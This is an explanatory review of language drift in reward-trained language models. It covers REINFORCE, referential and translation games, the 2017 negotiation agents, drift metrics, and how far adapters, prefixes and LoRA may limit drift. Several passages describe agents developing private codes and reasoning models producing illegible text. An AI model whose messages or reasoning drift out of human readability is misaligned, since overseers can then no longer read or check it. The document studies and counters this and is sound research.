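# Language drift in reward-trained language models, and how far training only a few parameters limits it

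## Language models, rewards and the meaning of language drift

In language drift, a language model's output moves away from natural language as the model is trained on a task reward. After enough of this training, a model that started out writing ordinary English may lose its grammar, use words for things they do not normally name, or settle into phrases that only its training partner acts on correctly. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, describe dialogue agents that slowly lose the syntactic and semantic properties of language when they are rewarded only for completing a task. The term is still used in recent work. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026), which trains small models on a reward derived from caregivers' reactions to children, treats drift as a known issue and adds a safeguard against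 it. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, apply the term to the odd and sometimes illegible text that reasoning models write before they answer.

One proposed remedy is to train only a small part of the model, such as an adapter (a small module added to it), and leave the rest unchanged. It is hard to judge whether this works without knowing what reward training changes and what kinds of drift the usual measurements can detect.

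### From next-token probabilities to rewards

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "the cat sat on the", a decent model gives "mat" a fairly high probability and "of" almost none. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers used to compute these probabilities, and a small model today has about a billion of them. The last step of the computation, the softmax, exponentiates each token's score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentiated scores, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one.

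Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $m = (m_1, \dots, m_T)$ for a message of $T$ tokens, and $c$ for whatever the model has in front of it, such as a prompt or an image. The probability of the whole message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithms add:

$$\log p_\theta(m \mid c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(m_t \mid m_{<t}, c)$$

Pretraining minimises the negative of the sum above over a very large collection of human text. At every position, the correct answer is the token that a person wrote, and training adjusts $\theta$ to make that token more probable. Each token therefore provides a separate correction towards human usage.

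Training on a reward has no such targets. The model produces a message, something outside the model scores the result, and that score is all the information training receives. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) gives the common formulation: the model is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions (here, tokens), and training maximises the task reward while keeping the policy close to a reference. The oldest way to do the maximising is REINFORCE, a policy-gradient rule:

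$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(m \mid c)$$

Here $m$ is a message sampled from the model and $r$ is its reward. The baseline $b$ estimates the expected reward, in the simplest version as a running average of past rewards. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(m \mid c)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make $m$ more probable, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the recent average is 0.6. The multiplier $r - b$ is then 0.4 for a successful message, which becomes a little more probable. For a failed message it is −1.6, four times as large in magnitude, and the message becomes less probable.

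Subtracting the baseline makes individual updates less noisy without changing their average direction, provided $b$ does not depend on the sampled message. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) replaces the running average with a small network trained to predict the reward from the model's internal state at each token. With either baseline, human language affects the update only through the initial value of $\theta$.

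### The referential game

Much of the direct evidence on drift comes from communication games, where researchers can check whether a message achieved its purpose. In the referential game, a speaker and a listener see the same set of images, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker produces a message, and the listener must use it to distinguish the target from the distractors.

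*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) uses one target and one distractor, both drawn from a set of 10,000 clip-art scenes with about six human captions each. The listener model turns the message and each image into vectors and picks the image whose vector has the larger dot product with the message's. The speaker gets a reward of 1 if the listener picks correctly and −1 if it doesn't. Because the experimenter knows which image is the target, the listener can learn from labelled examples, and only the speaker needs REINFORCE. The listener may train alongside the speaker (a joint listener) or keep the parameters it had before the game began (a fixed listener). This choice matters a good deal for drift, because a joint listener can adjust to whatever the speaker produces.

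Tests with people using human-written captions indicate how hard the game is. When the describer could not see the distractor and sent one of the target's captions at random, listeners picked the correct image in 92% of the easy pairs and 81% of the difficult ones. When the describer saw both images and could choose a caption that told them apart, listeners were correct in 100% of the easy pairs and 97% of the difficult ones. Each condition had only 50 rounds, but the results suggest that a true and fluent sentence is often not enough, and that the model must learn from the reward which true details to mention.

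### Three kinds of drift

The same study divides drift into three kinds. A target picture might show a girl flying a kite beside a tree, while a distractor shows her flying it beside a pond.

*Structural drift* is a loss of fluency and grammar. The speaker produces "kite kite girl tree tree".

*Semantic drift* is a loss of the ordinary link between words and what they describe. For example, the speaker might call every kite a "spoon" and produce sentences like "a girl is flying a spoon beside a tree".

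In *pragmatic drift*, messages stay grammatical and literally true but take on a meaning that only the speaker and listener share. For example, "a girl is flying a kite" fits both pictures, but the listener picks the one with the tree because, over many rounds, the pair has come to use "flying a kite" for trees and "holding a kite" for ponds. A human reader who doesn't know this convention can only guess which picture the speaker means.

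Real output often mixes these. Lee and colleagues trained pairs of translation models, one to turn French into English and the other to turn that English into German, with the quality of the German as the reward. One such pair came to use "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test sentences whose human English version contained "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words. One of the English messages was "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", which is also ungrammatical, yet the German translation correctly described a child sitting on a rock.

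In work on text-to-image models, "language drift" instead means that a word loses its general meaning when someone tunes a model on a few pictures of one particular subject.

### How researchers measure it

No single number covers all three kinds, and several of the usual ones mislead in specific ways.

For structural drift, the standard tool is the log-probability of the message under an independent language model, one that the reward training never touched. Ordinary English scores high (close to zero) and word salad scores low. But the score is a sum over tokens, each of which can only lower it, so longer messages score worse for being longer. Dividing by the number of tokens gives a per-token score, and the two can rank the same pair of messages in opposite order. In this invented case, with natural logarithms and each word counted as one token, the broken message wins on the whole-message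 score and loses badly per token:

| Message | Tokens | Probability of each token | Whole-message score | Per-token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kite tree" | 2 | 0.02, then 0.01 | −8.5 | −4.3 |
| "the girl is flying a red kite beside a tree" | 10 | 0.3 throughout | −12.0 | −1.2 |

Papers often report the per-token score as perplexity, the exponential of its negative, where lower values mean more predictable text. The first message has a perplexity of about 71 and the second 3.3. Lazaridou and colleagues instead report scores for whole messages. The speaker that drifted furthest in their study, which repeats the word "camping" in a sample message, scores −442, compared with about −9 for a plain captioning model. Some of that difference is surely due to message length, but the totals alone cannot show how much.

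A language model that scores only the text also cannot detect whether a message has the right meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of a speaker that is supposed to convey two elephants and a lion but sends "democracy is a political system", which is perfectly good English. To catch such cases, researchers use a separate captioning model to compute the log-probability of the message *given the image*. This score falls when the words do not fit the image, but also when the grammar breaks down, so a low value suggests semantic drift only if the text-only score has not fallen too.

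If human descriptions of the same thing exist, one can instead measure how much the message overlaps with them. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and the simplest measure is the share of the message's 1-grams or 3-grams that also occur in the human reference. BLEU, the standard score in machine translation, combines these shares for runs of one to four words and penalizes output shorter than the reference. It usually ranges from 0 to 100. The French–English–German game gives a clear example of drift, since reward training raised the BLEU score of the final German from 16.30 to 24.51 while that of the intermediate English fell from 27.18 to 12.38.

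BLEU scores depend on length as well as wording. Lee and colleagues found that their speaker, which had no incentive to stop, kept sending the same token, and each extra word lowered the score. They therefore capped each English message at the length of its French source, so that a lower score would reflect the wording. Because BLEU measures word overlap, it also gives low scores to acceptable paraphrases. Lee and colleagues give "a pair of elephants and a large feline" as an acceptable message for "2 elephants and 1 lion", though the two share only the words "elephants and".

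None of these scores can detect pragmatic drift, since the message in that case is fluent and true. The usual proxy is the gap between the training partner's success and a human's on the same messages. In an extreme case, Lazaridou and colleagues trained a speaker on reward alone, without any human language, and it achieved 98% success with its partner but only 50%, the chance rate, with people. Those messages were unreadable, however, and the gap is specific evidence of pragmatic drift only when the other scores are good.

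The last measure compares whole distributions. The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from $P$, of how much higher their log-probability is under $P$ than under $Q$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. If the base model (the pretrained model before reward training) splits evenly between two words and the trained model splits them 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.37 when the trained model is $P$ and 0.51 when the base model is $P$. With the trained model as $P$, the divergence grows large when the trained model writes things to which the base model gives low probability, and with the base model as $P$, it grows large when the trained model almost never produces things that the base model would have written. Researchers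 can't compute the sum for full messages, so they estimate it from samples.

Estimating KL divergence from the base model takes little compute, and a common safeguard is a KL penalty, a term that penalizes this divergence during training. But KL divergence is an indirect measure of drift, because a speaker that switches from mentioning the kite to mentioning the tree diverges from the base model even if its English remains flawless.

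Sullivan and Koller avoid that problem by comparing the model with human language instead of the base model. They define the drift of a model $\pi$ as the average over prompts $x$ of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^{(HL)}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))$, where $P^{(HL)}$ is the distribution of what people would write. Nobody has $P^{(HL)}$, so their experiments instead measure how well other language models can follow the text. The definition is also broader than the everyday idea of language drift, because it covers the final answer as well as the reasoning before it. A model that starts giving correct answers where people usually err therefore counts as having drifted, even if its prose has not changed.

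### The negotiation agents of 2017

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, ran into the problem while building agents that bargain in English. Two agents exchanged messages to agree on how to split a shared pool of books, hats and balls. Each had its own hidden point values for the items, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 such dialogues between people and trained a recurrent network to imitate them. The network wrote fluently but accepted bad deals too readily, so they trained it further with REINFORCE, using the points won as the reward, a running average as the baseline, and a discount that gave tokens near the end of a dialogue more weight.

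When this stage updated both agents, their messages stopped being English, which the paper mentions in a single sentence. Facebook's *Deal or no deal*, the company's announcement of the work, says the agents "developed their own language for negotiating". The Atlantic printed a sample that June, which Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me to* (2017) reproduces. In it, one agent keeps sending "balls have zero to me to me to me" and the other answers with variations on "you i everything else". A spokesperson told the magazine that conversations like this sometimes still ended in a deal. One of the researchers said in Pacific Standard's *Art(ificial Mastery) of the Deal* that there was "no particular reason" for two bots to use human language. The Independent reported that the researchers wanted bots that could talk to people and these could not, contrary to the story that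 later circulated of a laboratory shutting them down in alarm.

To limit the drift, they updated only one agent, kept its partner fixed as the original imitator, and made one ordinary update on the human dialogues after every four reward updates. The remaining drift was small. The perplexity of human messages under the model rose from 5.47 for the imitator to 5.86 after reward training. Lewis and colleagues caution that this need not mean worse language, because an agent with a different bargaining strategy will also find human messages less predictable. Perplexity is also a weak measure of drift here because it scores human text under the trained model instead of the trained model's text under an independent one. An agent that wrote gibberish in half its messages and perfectly human text in the other half would lose only about 0.7 in log-probability per message, or less than 0.1 per word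 at the average message length of 7.6 words. The observed rise in perplexity corresponds to a loss of about 0.07 per token.

With failed negotiations counted as zero, the reward-trained agent also did worse against humans than against the imitator it had practised on, averaging 4.3 points out of 10 instead of 7.1. The imitator itself averaged 4.7 against humans. Lewis and colleagues attributed the agent's lower score against humans, which could look like pragmatic drift, mostly to hard bargaining. The agent tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked on the imitator but led people to walk away.

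## Why a task reward pulls a model away from natural language

The negotiation agents kept most of their English, but only one of them was being updated, and it continued to train on human dialogues. Without those two safeguards, little in the training keeps the agents' wording close to natural English.

### The reward leaves the wording open

A task reward depends on what happens after the message, such as which image the listener picks or how many points the agent wins. Messages that lead to the same outcome earn the same reward, however much they differ as English. If the target picture shows a girl flying a kite beside a tree, "the girl near the tree", "girl tree" and "tree tree tree" may all lead the listener to pick it, and each would then earn a reward of 1. In most tasks, very many messages would work, but people would write only a small share of them. Sullivan and Koller make the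 same point about reasoning models, where a reward for the correct final answer puts no pressure on the text before it.

This permits drift but doesn't cause it. If every message got the same reward, the expected update would be zero, and the model would on average keep the base model's preference for English. In practice the rewards are rarely equal, and small differences add up over thousands of updates. The updates are also noisy. When the baseline is slightly too low, every message the model samples becomes more probable, including an odd one it produced by chance. And because the same parameters produce every message, a change that raises the reward in one context, such as leaving out "the", tends to show up in others.

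### A worked example

Suppose a speaker sees a brown dog and has only two messages available. The base model gives "a brown dog" a probability of 0.98 and "dog dog dog" a probability of 0.02. The natural message earns 0.80 on average and the broken one 0.95, perhaps because this particular listener relies heavily on the word "dog" and is less likely to miss it when it comes three times. The mean reward is

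$$\bar r = 0.98 \times 0.80 + 0.02 \times 0.95 = 0.803$$

Each message has a logit, the score that the softmax converts into a probability. For a message $i$ with probability $p_i$, logit $z_i$ and average reward $r_i$, the gradient of the mean reward is

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

This quantity is the probability that the model sends the message, multiplied by how far the message's reward exceeds the average. REINFORCE estimates it from samples. For "dog dog dog" it is 0.02 × (0.95 − 0.803), or about 0.003. For "a brown dog" it is 0.98 × (0.80 − 0.803), or about −0.003. The natural message becomes less likely despite its high reward, because that reward is slightly below average.

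A gradient of 0.003 is tiny, but it compounds because $p_i$ is one of its factors. With a learning rate of 1 applied directly to the logits, "dog dog dog" takes about 90 steps to go from 2% to 4%, fewer than 50 more to reach 8%, and about 190 in total to become as likely as "a brown dog". As the mean reward rises towards 0.95, "a brown dog", whose reward stays at 0.80, falls further below average.

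A real model chooses among far more messages, and a complete broken sentence may be so improbable at first that training never samples it. In that case, drift has to begin with small departures that the model occasionally produces, such as a missing article or a repeated noun. Those that increase the reward become common, and further departures can build on them.

The same formula explains why the natural message doesn't recover. Suppose "a brown dog" has fallen to 2% and the two rewards then become equal. Both messages now receive the average reward, so the expected gradient is zero and "a brown dog" stays at 2%. Even if it regained an advantage of 0.15, its probability would rise as slowly as that of "dog dog dog" did. If its probability is so low that the model never samples it, no update rewards it.

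When the model trains on human text instead, the gradient on the logit of the correct message is $1 - p_i$, which is largest when the model has almost stopped producing that message. If the model produces "a brown dog" 2% of the time, one supervised example gives a gradient of 0.98, more than 300 times what the reward advantage of 0.15 would give. This probably helps explain why one supervised update after every four reward updates was enough to keep the negotiation agent close to English.

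The direction of the drift depends on what helps the listener, so the result need not be gibberish. *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations* (2026) uses drift as a research tool. Its agents first learn an artificial language from labelled examples and then communicate under REINFORCE, which can change the language wherever that makes communication more successful. Earlier simulations of this kind produced a trade-off between word order and case marking like the one in human languages. Those researchers wanted the language to change, but a developer who wants a model to keep speaking English has no guarantee that the changes that help the listener will preserve English.

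### When the listener learns too

A fixed listener limits this drift somewhat. If the listener learned from ordinary English and never changes, a speaker that starts calling children "punks" will usually lose reward, because the listener still takes "punk" to mean something else. The limit is imperfect, as "dog dog dog" shows, but the reward still depends on what words mean in English.

That tie disappears when the listener is also learning. If the speaker calls every kite a "spoon" and every spoon a "kite", and the listener has swapped the two words as well, every round of the game ends as it did before. The same holds for any one-to-one recoding of the vocabulary, so the joint reward carries no information about which of these codes is English.

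The pair can reach such a code gradually. By chance, the speaker sends "punk" for a picture of a child. The listener, which receives the correct answer after each round, learns that "punk" sometimes goes with children. Using "punk" for a child then earns slightly more reward, so the speaker sends it more often, which gives the listener more examples to learn from. In the two-message example, the 0.95 for "dog dog dog" would therefore rise during training. Lu and colleagues call this process co-adaptation.

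Language drift appeared in a toy game where a speaker names an object's properties and a listener tries to recover them. The game has 3,125 objects. Each object has five properties, each with five possible values, and every value has its own word in a language the researchers defined. On new objects, the pretrained speaker got about 65% of the words right, and the pretrained listener got about 65% of the properties right. Training them together raised both scores, but the listener ended up recovering more properties than the speaker had named correctly, so some messages worked despite containing wrong words. For one value, another word gradually replaced the correct one completely.

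The drift in this game was mild, and it appeared only because Lu and colleagues taught the agents the language from just ten objects. With more examples, the agents solved the game fully in the intended language and did not drift. When agents have learned a language well and already earn the full reward with it, further reward training changes it little.

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021) reports something similar in a strategy game, where an instructor model sends orders and an executor model carries them out. For each order to build a certain type of unit, the researchers measured how often the executor built a different type, then summed these rates over all the orders. The total was 2.98 when the pair trained jointly on one version of the game and 1.98, still a good deal of mismatch, when they trained on several. Presumably a private code is harder to develop when it must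 work in every version.

Removing co-adaptation altogether would have a downside. *Emergent Communication* (2022) divides the speaker's loss into an information part, which measures how much information the messages carry, and a co-adaptation part, which measures how well speaker and listener fit each other. The co-adaptation part kept improving on training data while it got worse on test data, the usual sign of overfitting, and the information part did not show this pattern. Yet when the researchers gave the co-adaptation part less weight, the agents generalized worse.

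### The French–English–German game

Lee and colleagues built their translation game to measure task success and the state of the English separately. The French-to-English speaker and the English-to-German listener are small recurrent networks that learned their language pairs from TED talk transcripts. Reward training then uses only the French and German from a set of about 30,000 image captions in French, English and German. The English captions are used only to check how the English that the speaker sends to the listener has changed.

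The speaker learns by REINFORCE. Its reward is the log-probability that the listener assigns to the correct German caption after reading the English message. The listener learns at the same time through ordinary supervised training on the correct German, so it can adapt to the speaker's messages.

Lee and colleagues also tried adding two further terms to the speaker's reward:

$$R = \log p_{\text{listener}}(\text{German} \mid m) + \beta_{1} \log p_{\text{LM}}(m) + \beta_{2} \log p_{\text{image}}(\text{image} \mid m)$$

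The $\beta_1$ term scores how plausible the message $m$ is as English under a separate language model. The $\beta_2$ term scores how well a separate image-retrieval model can match the message to the captioned picture, which the paper calls grounding. The main results, averaged over three runs for the reward-trained speakers, were as follows:

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
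| None beyond pretraining | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Listener only, speaker fixed | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with image term | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with language model of Wikipedia text | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with language model of MS COCO captions | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Both, with Wikipedia language model and image term | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Both, with MS COCO language model and image term | 26.24 | 27.86 |

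The speakers with extra terms both kept more of their English and produced better German than those trained on the task reward alone, so a high score did not require drift. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints confine the search to a smaller and more stable set of languages. Part of the gain with MS COCO may come from that language model having learned from image captions, the style of text the game uses. The Wikipedia model doesn't have this advantage, but it still raised the English score by 9 points and the German score by more than 2.

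Most of the improvement in English came from the language model. The image term alone recovered less than 2 BLEU points, and adding it to the Wikipedia language model gained about 2 more. That second gain was statistically significant in a test on the sentences from one run per setting, but it is about as large as the variation between runs. BLEU may also understate the benefit of the image term, because it gives low scores to good paraphrases.

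To describe an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the drifted speaker began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several more times. "Teaching" evidently stood for "man", and the listener produced the German for an older man looking at a table, but changed his black jacket to a black shirt. In another case, the speaker mentioned a coach twice and the listener translated him as a player, so the private code also lost information.

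Word counts show the same repetition. On the image captions, distinct tokens made up 87% of the pretrained speaker's messages, close to the 91% of the human captions. After training on the task reward alone, the share fell to 65%. The speaker repeated itself more within each message even though its vocabulary over the whole set grew from 2,867 distinct tokens to 3,197.

The drifted speaker also neglected the most common words, perhaps because words like "the" do little to distinguish one caption from another. When the human English contained the infinitive marker "to", the drifted speaker produced it only 22% of the time. The language-model term raised this to 55%, and adding the image term raised it to 62%. For nouns, the language-model term raised the rate only from 38% to 39%, and adding the image term raised it to 43%. Lee and colleagues don't report these rates for the pretrained speaker,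 so the rates are better evidence of what the extra terms preserve than of how much the task reward destroyed.

The language-model term caused its own distortion. Speakers trained with it overused frequent tokens and ended captions with stray quotation marks, which are common in language models' training text but rare in captions. The speaker that used "punk" for "child" was trained on the task reward alone. Lee and colleagues still found similar swaps, though fewer, when they added the language model, and none when they used both terms.

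The row with the fixed speaker is the most relevant to training only a few parameters, because it is the limiting case, in which none of the speaker's parameters are trained. Such a speaker cannot drift, so its English score stays at 27.18. The German score still reached 22.37, a gain about three quarters as large as the one from training both models on the task reward. Training all of the speaker's parameters added only 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between runs, and reduced the English score by more than half. Lee and colleagues tested nothing between these two extremes, so their results don't show which one a speaker with, say, 1% of its parameters trainable would more closely resemble.

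### How severe the drift is

Lu and colleagues, who had the original code, reran the game but replaced REINFORCE with an approximation that lets the listener's gradient flow back through the discrete words to the speaker. English BLEU fell from 29.39 to 14.5, a loss of 14.9 points (the paper's text lists 10.2, which doesn't match its table).

Much of that loss came from long messages. When Lu and colleagues capped the message length, as Lee and colleagues had done throughout, English BLEU fell only to 23.41. By two other measures, the cap preserved most of the meaning but hardly any of the fluency. Given the English message, an independent image model picked the right one of 20 pictures 21.9% of the time before the game, 9.7% after uncapped training and 18.9% after capped training. The negative log-probability of the messages under an independent language model, which is higher for less natural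 text, rose from 2.49 to 5.33 without the cap and to 5.04 with it.

Human judges noticed the drift too. Twenty-two people compared pairs of English translations. They preferred the pretrained speaker's version to the uncapped speaker's in 84% of cases when they saw only the English, and in 75% when they also saw the French.

*Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization*, a 2022 InterNLP workshop paper by Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, is the main challenge to these results. Some of its co-authors helped produce the results it questions, including one who worked on the original game and two of Lu's collaborators. The team rebuilt the game and ran plain REINFORCE with five random seeds. German BLEU rose from 18.0 to 30.3, while English BLEU fell only from 32.6 to 30.0. The team concluded that earlier accounts had overstated how severe drift is.

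They list several differences that might explain the milder result, including a simpler baseline, no limit on gradient size and a different order of text preprocessing. The explanation they prefer is that earlier researchers kept training after the German score had levelled off, and the extra updates damaged the English for no benefit. They propose stopping when the sum of the English and German scores peaks, and they chose learning rates so that each method would reach that point at around 40,000 updates.

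The argument is partly right, because drift clearly depends on how long training lasts. But it doesn't describe the earlier work quite accurately. Lee and colleagues stopped according to the German score on held-out data, and Lu and colleagues reported each system at its best German score. In both cases, the English had already collapsed when the task score peaked. A stopping rule that includes English BLEU also requires human English for comparison, which most applications of reward training don't have. Results from using such a rule show that careful stopping can limit drift, but they don't show what happens when the reward is the only guide.

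Noukhovitch and colleagues also started from better translators and computed BLEU with different software, and they warn that their scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Differences in scoring are unlikely to explain the whole gap between a loss of 15 points and one of 2.6. More importantly, BLEU was their only measure of the English. In Lu's capped runs, a loss of 6 BLEU points came with a large loss of fluency, so messages may read badly even when BLEU falls only modestly.

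A later paper from the same group weakens the objection further. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) repeated the game for 50,000 updates with transformers, the architecture of current language models. REINFORCE reached the highest German score of any method they tried, but the English score fell from 36.2 to 29.6, and they write that it "drifts significantly". Every trained speaker's English improved at first, probably because the speakers were adapting from talks to captions, and then got worse. Comparing only the start and end scores therefore understates how much English a speaker loses after its peak.

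Plain reward training reduced English BLEU in every version of the experiment, but by anywhere from 2.6 to 15 points, so the results support the direction of the effect much better than any particular size. Implementation details evidently matter a lot in this game. The 2022 team also failed to reproduce the benefit of Lu's remedy, even after months working with its authors.

In the workshop paper, Noukhovitch and colleagues also tested the trained listener on real English captions and found almost no deterioration in its German. After training with a REINFORCE speaker, the listener even handled real English better than one trained with a fixed speaker. So a listener can learn a drifted code without forgetting the ordinary one, and co-adaptation in this game was largely one-sided. Joint training may therefore be safe for a booking system that only has to understand customers, but not for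 one that has to talk to them.

All of these studies also include a fixed speaker, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the gain in German depended on changing the speaker at all. Scores are comparable only within a row:

| Experiment | English BLEU before and after reward training | German BLEU, pretrained | German BLEU, speaker fixed | German BLEU, speaker trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
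| Lee and colleagues | 27.2 to 12.4 | 16.3 | 22.4 | 24.5 |
| Lu and colleagues, no length cap | 29.4 to 14.5 | 15.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 |
| Lu and colleagues, length cap | 29.4 to 23.4 | 15.7 | 22.0 | 26.9 |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2022, recurrent networks | 32.6 to 30.0 | 18.0 | 25.1 | 30.3 |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2023, transformers | 36.2 to 29.6 | 23.8 | 30.8 | 33.2 |

Training the listener alone accounts for 55% to 75% of the improvement in each row. The remaining 2 to 5 BLEU points required changes to the speaker, and all parameters were trainable in every speaker in the table that changed.

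## What a small trained part can and cannot change

Training a small part of a model falls somewhere between the fixed speaker of the translation games, which kept all of its English, and the fully trainable speakers, which lost some. The number of trainable parameters is a poor guide to how close a method comes to the fixed speaker.

### Where the trainable parts go

The common methods all modify a transformer. A transformer looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which mixes in information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

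**Bottleneck adapters.** Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted a small network after the attention part and another after the feed-forward part of every layer. Each one computes

$$\text{Adapter}(h) = h + W_{\text{up}}\, f(W_{\text{down}}\, h + b_{\text{down}}) + b_{\text{up}}$$

Here $h$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, $W_{\text{down}}$ compresses it to $m$ numbers, $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands the result back to $d$ numbers. Each adapter has $2md + d + m$ parameters. The base model was the larger version of BERT, with $d$ = 1,024 and 24 layers, so adapters with $m$ = 64 have about 6.3 million parameters in total, or 2% of the model's 330 million. The adapters' weights start near zero, so at first $h$ passes through almost unchanged.

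On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the adapters averaged 80.0 and full fine-tuning 80.4. The team froze the rest of the model except for the final classification layer and the layer normalization parameters, which rescale the vectors passed between parts of the network.

**Prefixes.** Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, left the layers alone and put trainable vectors in front of the text. Attention reads these vectors as if they came from earlier tokens:

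$$h_i = \begin{cases} P_\theta[i] & \text{if } i \text{ is a prefix position} \\ \mathrm{LM}_\phi(z_i, h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In this formula, $h_i$ is the intermediate vectors of all layers at position $i$, $z_i$ is the token there, $\phi$ is the frozen model and $P_\theta$ is the table of trainable numbers. In the medium-sized GPT-2, one prefix position takes up 49,152 numbers, because each of the 24 layers needs two vectors of 1,024. Li and Liang trained 250,000 parameters, or about five positions, to make a model with 345 million parameters describe restaurants.

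**LoRA.** Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, added a trainable product of two thin matrices to existing weight matrices. A frozen matrix $W_0$ would turn its input $x$ into $W_0x$, and the adapted version computes

$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

$A$ has $r$ rows, $B$ has $r$ columns, and the developer sets the scale $\alpha$. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model. When the rank $r$ is 1, $A$ measures how strongly $x$ points in one direction, and the model adds a second direction, $B$, in proportion to that measurement. A rank of 8 allows eight such pairs.

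*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of parameters LoRA trains for one matrix as the rank times the sum of the input and output sizes. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, that is 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.39% of the matrix's 16.8 million entries. But the product $BA$, which LoRA adds to the matrix, is also 4,096 by 4,096 and usually has few zeros, so it changes nearly all 16.8 million weights.

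VeRA, a smaller form described by He, Ye and colleagues (2026) in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, keeps $A$ and $B$ random and fixed and trains only the factors that scale their directions. *Label-free steering* (2026) trains about 100,000 bias parameters, which are numbers added to a layer's vectors regardless of the input. Its reward doesn't require known correct answers. The model answers each question several times, and answers that match the majority earn the reward.

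### Reasons to expect less drift

The most intuitive reason is that the frozen weights still contain everything the base model learned about grammar. Li and Liang's experiments give this some indirect support. They trained GPT-2 to turn data tables into sentences on nine topics and then tested it on five others. These are the BLEU scores for the medium-sized model:

| What they trained | Topics seen in training | New topics |
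|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 64.2 | 27.7 |
| Top two layers only | 53.6 | 18.9 |
| Adapters (3% of parameters) | 60.4 | 48.3 |
| Prefix (0.1%) | 62.9 | 45.6 |

Prefixes and adapters did far better on new topics than full fine-tuning. Li and Liang suggest that preserving the pretrained parameters may help, but they call the reason an open question. Freezing most of the model doesn't seem to be enough on its own, since the version that trained only the top two layers did worst. The prefix's advantage was much smaller in the larger GPT-2, where it scored 47.7 on new topics and full fine-tuning scored 43.1. These models were trained to imitate human sentences, so the experiment measured how well they generalized from human text, not how they would respond to a reward that leaves the wording open.

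For prefixes, there is a more specific argument: a prefix can only condition the frozen model, much as a prompt does. Attention gives each position a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and outputs a weighted average. If the prefix takes a share $\lambda$ of the total weight, then

$$\text{output} = (1-\lambda)\,(\text{output without the prefix}) + \lambda\,(\text{average over the prefix})$$

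A prefix shrinks all the attention weights on the actual text by the same factor. If "kite" had twice the weight of "tree" without the prefix, it still does with it. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), which credits this result to Petrov and colleagues, notes that it holds only within one layer. A prefix in a lower layer changes the vectors that higher layers receive, which can change the words those layers weight most. This may be why *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) finds that prefixes alter attention patterns significantly, and that longer prefixes alter them more.

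A prefix seems unable to achieve some targets. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives the example of a network pretrained to predict flips of coins whose biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. No prefix can make it predict optimally when the coins have only two possible biases. Roughly, a prefix acts like extra evidence, which can narrow the network's estimate to around one bias but can't leave exactly two candidates. Changing the weights is more flexible. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a related limit by constructing a dataset that no trained prompt can make a one-layer transformer memorize.

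Limits like these probably don't rule out language drift. Li and Liang point out that trained vectors are strictly more expressive than a text prompt, because they don't have to match the embedding of any real word. Most chat models will write "dog dog dog" if someone asks them to. A prefix can have the same effect as that request, so a frozen model with a prefix can produce the broken message too. Besides good grammar, the frozen weights contain what the model learned from keyword lists, song lyrics and badly written web pages.

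A low-rank update has a different restriction. At rank 8, it leaves the matrix's output unchanged for any input perpendicular to all eight rows of $A$, and any change it does make is a combination of the eight columns of $B$. The model can therefore learn fewer functions, which might rule out a private code that gives hundreds of words new meanings. But the restriction loosens as the rank increases, and Hu and colleagues note that LoRA then approaches full fine-tuning. Prefixes are also less restricted in this way than their size suggests. Attention runs in several heads, and *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) shows that a prefix can make a full-rank change to a head's output once it has as many positions as the head has dimensions. In the medium-sized GPT-2, that takes 64 positions, whereas an adapter would need $m$ = 1,024 to make a full-rank change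 to the whole attention output.

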